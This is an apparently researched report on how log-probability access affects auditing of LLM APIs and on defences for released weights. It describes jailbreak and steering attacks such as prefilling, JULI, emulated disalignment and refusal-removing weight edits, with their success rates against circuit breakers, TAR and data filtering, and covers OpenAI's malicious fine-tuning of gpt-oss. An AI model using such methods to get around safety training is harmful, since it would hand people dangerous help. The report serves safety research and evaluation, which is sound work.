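Without log-probabilities, customers lose a cheap way to check that a provider is still running the model they chose. Providers sometimes change a model's weights, instructions or hardware without announcing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

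The earlier log-probability method from Chauvin and colleagues sends the letter "x", requests one token in reply, and tests whether the average log-probabilities differ between two periods.

The researchers compared it with two methods that use only text, testing all three on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They measured the probability that each method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

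| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer text samples | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which involved open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. Nobody outside the providers could confirm what had happened. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Some of the shifts could have come from new hardware or software rather than a different model.

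Small interface changes can also hinder this kind of monitoring. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which makes a one-token check more expensive.

A newer text-only method, B3IT, has made the loss of log-probabilities less serious. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely next token. At a very low temperature, even a tiny shift between their logits changes the output noticeably. If two tokens have equal logits and one gains 0.02, its probability rises from 50% to only 50.5% at a temperature of 1, but to 88% at a temperature of 0.01. An auditor can detect the larger change by sampling the prompt several times.

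Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues report that B3IT performs about as well as log-probability monitoring and costs one-thirtieth as much as earlier text-only methods. They easily found suitable prompts for most of the 131 endpoints they tested. But the method depends on a very low temperature, and some newer Claude models no longer accept a temperature setting. A provider that withdraws both log-probabilities and the temperature setting could leave auditors with only the more expensive methods.

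### Confidence and automated judging

Log-probabilities also give developers a rough measure of a model's confidence. The developer who asked OpenAI about the return of log-probabilities had used them to judge whether answers based on retrieved documents were reliable, but could no longer do so after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini.

Log-probabilities have a similar use when one model grades another's work. Suppose a judge gives a rating of 3 a probability of 20%, a rating of 4 a probability of 50% and a rating of 5 a probability of 30%. G-Eval weights each rating by its probability to get an average of 4.1, which distinguishes between answers better than a plain 4. The alternative is to ask the judge to state its confidence as a number. Researchers used to advise against this because models tended to be overconfident and favoured round numbers.

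Hsiao found that this advice does not hold for newer models. He warns the judge that it has been overconfident and asks it to argue for both answers before deciding. He compared this method with G-Eval on four GPT models, using expert ratings of article summaries. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, stated confidence agreed with the experts more than G-Eval did on the more subjective criteria. Its agreement with the experts also rose steadily from one model generation to the next, while G-Eval's fluctuated.

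The added instructions also worked better with newer models in a test of whether text was faithful to its sources. They lowered older models' accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points and raised newer models' accuracy by 0.7.

Stated confidence is therefore a reasonable replacement for log-probabilities in this kind of judging, though the direct comparison covers only one company's models and one dataset. Stated confidence is still imprecise. In the faithfulness test, it differed from actual accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points for GPT-5.4, even with the new instructions, and 4.1 points for the older GPT-4o.

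### Outside audits

Other audits need the probabilities themselves. Finlayson and colleagues showed that the set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature. If a service's logits change but the set stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. An auditor could also use the signature to catch a company selling someone else's open model as its own. Reading the signature requires full outputs, so OpenAI's 2024 change made both these audits and the attack much more expensive. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) proposes a signature that is harder to fake, but reading it also requires log-probabilities.

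Tests for memorized training data are another example. Liu, Evans and Xiong measure protection by how many requests an attacker would need, on average, to make a model reproduce a protected passage. If each of 50 tokens in a passage has a probability of 90%, the chance of producing the whole passage in one attempt is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an attacker would need about 194 attempts on average. An auditor can calculate this directly from the token probabilities, but has to make hundreds of attempts to estimate it from text alone. The probabilities would also help an attacker choose which passages to try.

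### Designs between full access and none

A provider that wants to keep some of these benefits can restrict log-probabilities in several ways. Researchers have tested only some of these restrictions, so parts of the table are inferences from how the attacks work.

| Design | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Return fewer top tokens | Attacks and audits that need long lists | JULI, which worked with five |
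| Keep logit bias from affecting the returned list | Cheap extraction of the final layer | Slower extraction through logit bias, and steering |
| Round the values or add noise | Precise extraction, detection of very small changes | Steering, which can work with rough values |
| Return none when the caller wrote the opening of the answer | Token-by-token steering such as JULI | Prefill attacks, and prompt searches guided by the first token |
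| Filter the finished answer | Harmful text, however the caller obtained it | Extraction, and distillation of harmless skills |
| Limit the number of requests | Extraction and large-scale distillation | Steering a few answers |
| Give fuller access only to vetted researchers | Anonymous misuse | Misuse by approved users |

Rounding to one decimal place would change the log-probability of "hot" in the soup example from −0.41 to −0.4, or from 66.5% to 67.0% as a probability. That hardly matters to a developer checking the model's confidence or to an attacker looking for a compliant token. Noise has to change the values more than this to be of much use. If the noise is fresh each time, a caller can cut it to a tenth by averaging 100 identical requests. A provider could prevent this by adding the same noise whenever it receives the same request, but Carlini and colleagues warn that enough noise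 to stop extraction could make the service less useful.

A provider could also return only the differences between the top tokens' log-probabilities. Suppose a caller learns that "hot" scores 1 higher than "cold" and knows that the hidden third token cannot score higher than "cold". The hidden token's probability could be anything from 0 to 21%. With ordinary log-probabilities, the caller would know it is exactly 9%.

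For the maths model with 20 tokens visible, Nie and colleagues calculate that ordinary log-probabilities leave an average of 17.6% of the probability unaccounted for. If the provider returned only the differences between log-probabilities, a caller could not rule out that as much as 90.8% lies outside the list. This would make the model's probabilities harder to reproduce, but it would also remove the measure of confidence that developers want. An attacker could still steer among the visible tokens just as well, because steering depends only on the differences.

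A more targeted restriction would withhold log-probabilities only when the caller has written the start of the model's answer. Monitoring and judging would still work because they use ordinary answers, but an attacker could no longer see the model's alternatives after each token they had forced. In 2023, OpenAI similarly stopped callers from combining log-probabilities with a setting that repeated the prompt in the output. An attacker could still quote the partial answer in an ordinary message and ask the model to continue it, but the model would then treat it as the user's words and might be more likely to refuse.

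Rate limits work best when harmful use needs far more requests than legitimate use. Finding the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 took up to 40 million requests, while monitoring a model hourly takes 24 a day. But steering a 200-token answer with JULI takes about 200 requests, so a limit low enough to prevent it would also stop many ordinary customers. Attackers can also spread requests over many accounts. Carlini and colleagues point out that detecting this requires tracking queries across all users, which creates a privacy risk.

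Output filters are the most direct way to deal with harmful answers. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request moderation scores for the prompt and the answer in the same response. These scores are optional, so they help a developer protect an application but do not stop a developer who wants harmful text. To stop such a developer, the provider has to run the filter itself and withhold the log-probabilities of any text it blocks.

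OpenAI's Daybreak programme already gives vetted security teams access in two tiers, with separate approval for models trained for tasks such as testing exploits. A similar arrangement could give auditors the log-probabilities and logits that Charnock and colleagues include in grey-box access. It would suit tests for memorized data or dangerous abilities, but it is a poor way to detect unannounced changes to a model, because a provider that knows the auditor's account could keep serving it the original model. Monitoring for such changes is more convincing when any customer can do it without telling the provider.

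### The case for wider exposure

Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should treat the information in log-probabilities as a feature rather than a flaw. They say that letting customers detect changes to a model builds trust, and that learning a model's hidden dimension does not help a competitor improve its own. Their argument is persuasive for extraction, where the demonstrated harm is small. But they wrote before JULI and did not consider the risk that callers would use log-probabilities to steer a model towards harmful answers.

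Some researchers want providers to offer more control as well as more information. In *Vector Prompt Interfaces Should Be Exposed to Enable Customization*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose letting customers replace written instructions with lists of numbers that act directly on the model's input. In a sentiment classification test, these vector prompts kept improving with more examples, while automatically optimized written prompts soon stopped improving. The researchers optimized the vectors with full access to an open model, so customers of a closed service would probably get worse results.

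Yang and colleagues argue that this need not make a model easier to copy. Misuse is a separate problem, because if customers can optimize a vector for any behaviour, an attacker can try to optimize one for compliance with harmful requests. The provider would still need to check the output.

The case for exposing log-probabilities is strongest for companies that host open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and read its probabilities, so withholding them protects no secrets and hardly slows a capable attacker. Customers also have good reason to check that the host is running the published model, since nearly all the suspected changes Chauvin and colleagues found involved open-weight models.

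## Attempts to make released weights resist steering

Controls on inputs and outputs cannot constrain someone who has downloaded a model's weights, as *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes, so a defence for released weights has to change what the model itself can produce. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts special tokens partway through an answer and reads the model's internal state there for signs of harm, but an attacker can avoid this check by using a decoder that never inserts the tokens.

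### Hiding knowledge and lacking it

Suppose a harmful question has ten plausible answers, one of them correct. Two models each refuse to answer 99% of the time, but only one has learned the correct answer.

| | Model that hides the answer | Model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99% | 99% |
| Correct answer | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| Nine wrong answers together | 0.09% | 0.9% |
| Correct answer once steering removes the refusal | 91% | 10% |

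The two models would score the same on ordinary safety tests but behave differently under steering. Lowering the probability of refusal leaves the relative odds of the other answers unchanged, so the first model then answers correctly nine times in ten, while the second does no better than chance. To get the correct answer from the second model, an attacker would need a guide model that could already produce it.

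Most defences built into weights are designed to make harmful knowledge harder to reach, but filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from learning it.

### Refusals that recover from a bad start

To correct shallow alignment, Qi and colleagues trained the Llama 2 7B chat model to refuse even after a harmful opening. They used 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off, often mid-sentence, and a refusal follows. They also trained the model to repeat its original answers to harmless requests, which helped keep it useful. The table shows attack success rates on their benchmark of harmful instructions.

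| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varying the decoding settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| GCG | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. Fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety training, although the attack success rate was often lower than for the original model.

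Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values. When models were fine-tuned on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% with this method and 88.9% with standard fine-tuning. This could protect a company that fine-tunes models for its customers, because the company controls the training method, but someone who holds the weights can use standard fine-tuning instead.

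In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look for tokens to which the base model still assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Most are punctuation, formatting and common words, not harmful content. The researchers take them as a sign that safety training changed the model's general behaviour but was incomplete, especially late in an answer.

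They first tested this idea with a decoder that penalizes such tokens in proportion to the difference between the two models' logits. This is roughly emulated disalignment in reverse, since it steers the aligned model further away from its base version. With four tokens prefilled, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. An attacker could leave this decoder out, so Bach and colleagues then trained a similar effect into the weights. The model learns to imitate a teacher whose logits are

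λ · aligned + (1 − λ) · base

With λ slightly above 1, the teacher amplifies the changes made by safety training. An additional penalty applies to tokens the base model favours. The table gives attack success rates for longer prefilled openings.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.1% | 16.4% |

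Scores on five general benchmarks changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points. The best result is on Llama 2, the oldest model and the most resistant to begin with. Qi and colleagues' method did almost as well on that model, at 0.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also reports that a staged training method improved resistance to prefilling. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer, the method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

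A model trained to resist prefilling can still be vulnerable to steering. Wang and colleagues attacked Qi and colleagues' recovery-trained model with JULI, which uses a small trained component to adjust the probabilities of every token. On AdvBench, prefilling a fixed opening had an information score of 1.74 out of 5 against the ordinary Llama 2 chat model and 0.00 against the recovery-trained one. JULI scored 3.50 against the ordinary model and 3.98 against the recovery-trained one. On a second set of requests, it scored 3.38 and 3.19, respectively. Across the two sets, recovery training had no clear effect on JULI's scores.

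The likely reason is that a fixed opening intervenes only once, while JULI can intervene whenever the model is about to refuse. Recovery training makes refusals more likely later in the answer, but a decoder can make them less likely again there. JULI's component also learns from the probabilities of the model it attacks, so it can adapt to refusals in unusual places.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers act on the calculation that leads to a harmful answer instead of adding refusals. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers that represents the text so far. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train the model so that these internal states no longer resemble the original ones when the text is harmful. The training minimizes

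max( 0, cos(h_new, h_original) )

where h_original is the original model's internal state on a harmful text and h_new is the state of the model in training. The cosine is 1 if the two states point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A second term keeps the states on harmless text close to what they were. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its internal state should move somewhere useless, so that it cannot continue coherently.

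Most of the harmful training examples contain only the answer, without the request that prompted it. If the request were included, the model's existing tendency to refuse might keep the harmful state from arising, leaving the training nothing to redirect.

On Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers reduced the average attack success rate in ten tests from 38.1% to 3.8%, and the rate for prefilling from 84.9% to 3.3%. The model's conversation quality score fell only from 8.05 to 8.00 out of 10. Zou and colleagues expected the defence to work against unfamiliar attacks because it responds to the harmful output, not the method used to obtain it.

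*Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) found that the original tests had probably overestimated this robustness. A stronger version of one of the attacks, which alters the numbers representing the input instead of its words, succeeded 100% of the time. Schwinn cautions that the result may not carry over to more realistic attacks. The result still matters for released weights, because anyone who has them can alter those numbers.

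### Steering a model with circuit breakers

Wang and colleagues also tested several steering attacks on a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers. The table compares the AdvBench information scores they measured on this version and on the ordinary one.

| Attack | Ordinary model | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Fixed opening | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Weak-to-strong jailbreaking | 1.26 | 0.42 |
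| LINT | 2.25 | 0.77 |
| JULI, full access | 3.44 | 2.35 |
| JULI, simulated interface with five tokens | 2.21 | 0.75 |
| Emulated disalignment | 3.02 | 3.36 |

Weak-to-strong jailbreaking did no better against the model with circuit breakers than sending the request without an attack. This is consistent with how circuit breakers work, since the attack relies on the large model to produce the content once the guide has pushed it past a refusal, and a model whose internal state is scrambled is less able to do so. But the attack was already weak on the ordinary model, so this is not a demanding test of the defense.

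JULI with full access is a better test. It kept 64% of its gain over the unattacked model, so the defended model's probabilities still contained a good deal of harmful information. Through the simulated interface, which shows only five tokens, it kept 19%. On MaliciousInstruct, the second set of requests, the figures were 59% and 49%, so the extra protection from the short list of tokens was not consistent across the two sets. Someone who has downloaded the weights is not limited to five tokens, so the relevant score for a released model is 2.35, which is much lower than 3.44 but still far from safe.

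Emulated disalignment had the highest score, but it tests the defence poorly because it draws its text from the base model, which has no circuit breakers. The attack uses the defended model only as something to steer away from, so if circuit breakers make a harmful token less likely in the defended model, the attack makes it more likely in the output. Even a perfect defence might therefore raise the score. The increase from 3.02 to 3.36 is too small to show this effect, since JULI's score on the ordinary model varied by 0.52 between repeated runs.

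Wang and colleagues describe the need for an unaligned base model as often impractical, but this need is practical to meet for Llama 3 8B because Meta also published the base version. Circuit breakers in the aligned version cannot stop anyone from using the base version, with or without emulated disalignment.

### Training against simulated attacks

Fine-tuning can also defeat circuit breakers. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several defended models in five ways and then tried to jailbreak them. The average attack success rate was 84.8% for a Llama 3 8B model with circuit breakers and 72.5% for the ordinary version.

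Their own method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), prepares a model for such attacks by simulating them. The system repeatedly takes the current weights, runs a short fine-tuning attack on them and measures how harmful the result is. It then changes the original weights so that the attack would have been less successful. With θ for the weights, it minimizes

λ₁ · (average harm loss after an attack on θ) + λ₂ · (loss of general ability in θ)

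The choice of harm loss mattered. When the researchers rewarded the model for predicting dangerous text badly after an attack, it learned to disrupt only the attacker's first few training steps, and the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead rewarded it for being uncertain, with its probability spread over many tokens, the simulated attacks failed from start to finish.

They tested the method on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions whose answers indicate expertise related to dangerous topics but are not dangerous themselves. The table shows accuracy averaged over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. Random guessing would score 25%. RMU is an earlier method that scrambles a model's internal states on dangerous topics.

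| Subject | No defence | RMU after attacks | TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% |

TAR lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a general-purpose model. It was also less reliable against fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. A version that protected refusals instead of restricting knowledge did much worse. Attacks on it succeeded 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, and its conversation score before any attack was 6.3, versus 8.1 for the ordinary model.

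Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two attacks that involve no fine-tuning, prefilling and a direct edit to the weights that weakens the model's tendency to refuse. They tested these against TAR and against SEAM, a "self-destructing" defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

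On Llama 3.1 8B, the edit raised the attack success rate against SEAM from 2% or less to between 73% and 96% on three benchmarks. Against TAR, it raised the rate from 5% to 26% on one benchmark and from 4% to more than 60% on another. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the edit worked, but ten well-chosen variants reached 85% of the full set's success rate on average. Prefilling alone added at most 10 percentage points, though Kuo and colleagues used only one simple opening. They proposed including the edit in the model's safety training, but this reduced success rates by only 10% to 20%.

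Kuo and colleagues conclude that the defended models still had their harmful knowledge and that the attacks only had to get past the refusals. If so, the models would also be open to steering, although neither study steered them with a second model. The result applies less clearly to TAR's stronger scores on WMDP, because Kuo and colleagues tested versions trained to refuse rather than to lose knowledge of a subject.

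### Filtering the training data

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining. A developer can therefore try to remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this for knowledge related to biological weapons, training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

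Their filter first searches every document for terms such as "pathogen". A document with at least two listed terms can then go to a small classifier, which checks whether the content is a concern. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents.

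O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge partly with multiple-choice questions from WMDP. Always picking the longest answer would score 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which they never showed the model the options together and compared the probability it gave each answer. The filtered models did no better than chance in this format. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

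The second format is especially informative about steering because a steering attack amplifies differences between the probabilities a model already assigns. If the correct answer is no more probable than the wrong ones, there is nothing useful to amplify. O'Brien and colleagues did not steer token probabilities, but they tried altering the models' internal activity. This recovered little in the second format. It worked surprisingly well on ordinary multiple-choice questions, and they suspect this is because the models had learned tricks for picking the right option.

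An attacker could still train a small guide on the missing material and use it to steer the filtered model. The guide would supply the knowledge, and the filtered model might add little, as in the proxy-tuning experiments with code.

The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as defences added after training withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breakers.

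*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports similarly selective effects in models that process protein sequences instead of language. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not other proteins. The models ranged from 35 million to 3 billion parameters, and the effect was greater in the larger ones.

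### What filtering leaves open

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breakers made them much worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

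This weakness matters less if the information is easy to find, because the attacker could read it without a model, and more if the model can search for scattered sources and explain or combine them. Partly because of this weakness, Tse and colleagues recommend using other defences alongside filtering, though they regard it as one of the most durable. They add that researchers do not yet know which training content leads to which abilities.

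Fine-tuning remains possible too. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training data. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and material about real weapons might be harder to get.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that much less fine-tuning could be enough. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and filtered it out of the training data of models with up to 1 billion parameters. They counted how many tokens of medical papers a filtered model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one.

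They also tested a stronger defence. At regular intervals during pretraining, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents the filter had removed. The table gives results for the largest model. The last three columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered model at predicting correct answers, before any fine-tuning.

| Defence | Tokens needed to catch up | Medicine | Biology | General subjects |
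|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Retraining the model took about 20 times as many tokens after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone. The advantage was only threefold in the smallest model, which had 113 million parameters, so the method may become more effective as models get larger. But retraining still took only 2 million tokens, about as much text as 15 to 20 novels.

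The filtered model here caught up after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted 300 million. The different tests probably explain much of this gap, though the models and subjects also differed. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs particular facts to answer WMDP questions. An attacker who wants correct instructions also needs the facts, so O'Brien and colleagues' test is closer to the real concern. However, it covers only one subject and one size of model.

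Filtering works less well for behaviour that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest that filtering can remove precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply. If so, filtering would do little to prevent the kind of hateful text that emulated disalignment produced.

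Filtering also removes knowledge that people need for legitimate purposes. The table shows that filtering out medicine reduced the model's performance on biology about a third as much as its performance on medicine. Suppression during pretraining harmed biology more in absolute terms, but it was more selective, since its effect on biology was about a seventh as large as its effect on medicine.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes dual-use knowledge as hard to filter correctly because its risk often depends on who uses it and how. For closed models, the paper suggests offering a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could instead use one filtered model and give trusted users access to a database of the missing information. A doctor or biologist who downloads filtered weights would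 have to supply that information themselves.

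## Deciding whether to release weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives everyone who downloads them all five levels of access. Besides steering the model, these users can fine-tune it or edit its weights directly to remove its tendency to refuse, a technique researchers often call abliteration. The developer therefore has to judge what the model could do for someone who has removed its safeguards by whichever method is easiest.

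### Steering compared with changing the weights

| Method | Work before first use | Extra cost of each answer | What the user can pass on | New knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | Almost none | None | A line of text | None |
| Steering with a guide model | Finding or training a small guide | Running the guide too | The guide and a modified decoder | Only what the guide knows |
| Editing out refusals | A little computation | None | A new set of weights | None |
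| Fine-tuning | Training data and computation | None | A new set of weights | Whatever the new data teaches |

Steering spares an attacker from training the large model, so it should save the most money on the largest models. But removing safeguards seems cheap even for those. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removing its safeguards at about $1,200. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, puts it at "a few thousand dollars in compute".

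Steering also makes every answer more expensive to generate. In the weak-to-strong experiments, two 7B models added about 20% to the computation of a 70B model. If removing refusals costs $1,200 once and steering adds 20% to the cost of every answer, steering is cheaper only until the user has spent $6,000 on running the large model. Most users would not pay the $1,200, because the first person to remove the refusals can publish the resulting model, as people have done for GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next.

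Steering also takes some skill, since the success of weak-to-strong jailbreaking varied widely between studies. By contrast, someone who downloads an edited model only has to run it.

Changing the weights need not make a model less capable. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss until its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the training could preserve its scores on tests such as a set of graduate-level science questions. By comparison, most of the general prefills that Struppek and colleagues tried made the same model clearly worse at maths.

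Once the weights are public, steering probably adds little risk. It could add more if someone can run a very large model but not train it and nobody has published an edited version, or if a hosting company's customer receives log-probabilities but can't upload modified weights. It could also add more if a future defence withstands fine-tuning and editing but not steering. Fine-tuning or a direct edit to the weights has usually defeated the defences tested so far.

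### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of an open release should include the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. Wallace and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, point out that developers of other recent open models had estimated possible harm by measuring how often the released version refused. Those refusal rates are of little use for estimating the harm a model could do once someone has removed its refusals.

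They therefore tried to build the most dangerous version of gpt-oss-120b they could, a process they call malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to comply with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to train it in biology and cybersecurity, and let it use tools such as a web browser.

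Testing only the released model can miss abilities hidden by its refusals. On one set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

The fine-tuned model did less well on other tests and still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than a non-refusing version of OpenAI's closed o3 model on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and about 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

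Cybersecurity training made little difference. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance. No version of the model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up too early, rather than to a lack of knowledge about hacking.

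OpenAI's criterion was whether the modified model reached "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach this level in either area, even after fine-tuning. OpenAI also asked whether the release would advance what open models could do in biology, and found that another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most tests.

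The second comparison was uneven because Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune every rival model in the same way and did not give the open ones the same tools. The tests therefore probably overstate how much gpt-oss added. But they acknowledge that marginal risk alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. If every new model scores 3 points above the best existing open model, each developer can call its contribution small, but ten releases will raise the best score by 30 points.

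They also checked whether it had helped that OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss. Compared with o4-mini, a closed model without this reduction, gpt-oss still scored about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. Halving these datasets is a much weaker measure than the near-complete filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tried, so this result does not count against filtering in general.

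### Whether the tests covered steering

Wallace and colleagues report no tests that changed gpt-oss's token probabilities during decoding, but they did try spending more computation on each task. In biology, they had the model answer multiple-choice questions several times and took the most common answer, which did not help. In cybersecurity, they had it propose several next actions and choose the best, which brought only minor gains. They list combining gpt-oss with other language models among the methods that might have improved its performance.

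The omission probably made little difference to the results on refusals, because fine-tuning had already brought the refusal rate close to zero and steering could not have lowered it much further. A guide with specialist knowledge could have contributed more, although the proxy-tuning experiments on code suggest that such a guide may do as well alone.

Steering could still be a useful check on this kind of testing. Fine-tuning may damage knowledge that steering leaves intact, as the proxy-tuning results suggested. If a steered model scored higher on a dangerous-capability test than the maliciously fine-tuned one, the developer would know that the fine-tuning had not produced the worst case. Since a developer usually has smaller models from the same family, the check would take little work compared with the rest of the tests.

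### The outside review

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, but METR's breakdown adds up to eight, perhaps because METR counts one as only partly addressed.

The most important question is how OpenAI decides that a model has reached High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain its reasoning. METR notes that o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The fourth, on errors in laboratory protocols, therefore seemed especially important to whether a model would count as High. Without a published threshold, outsiders can check the scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

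The review was also narrow. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The threat model also omitted some scenarios, such as one in which a biotechnology company retrains the model for legitimate work and publishes the result, which an attacker with fewer resources could then adapt. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of its published account. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft but says its conclusions did not change.

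Wallace and colleagues describe further limits that could make the true worst case more dangerous than the one they measured. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools and did not try putting the filtered documents back into the training data.

### Government tests of Chinese open models

Governments usually test an open model without the developer's help, and often after its release. For example, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. CAISI ran the model on its own servers but did not fine-tune it or remove its refusals. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily someone could misuse the model through prompts.

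This matters less for hacking than for biology. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building software exploits, so removing its safeguards would have changed little. It scored 21.4% on the full benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In biology, GLM-5.2 refused some sensitive questions. CAISI measured whether it complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the assessment can't show how useful a version without refusals would be. OpenAI's method is better suited to that question.

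Governments can test a model before its weights are published if the developer first offers it as a hosted service. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 this way on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They could run only a small set of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

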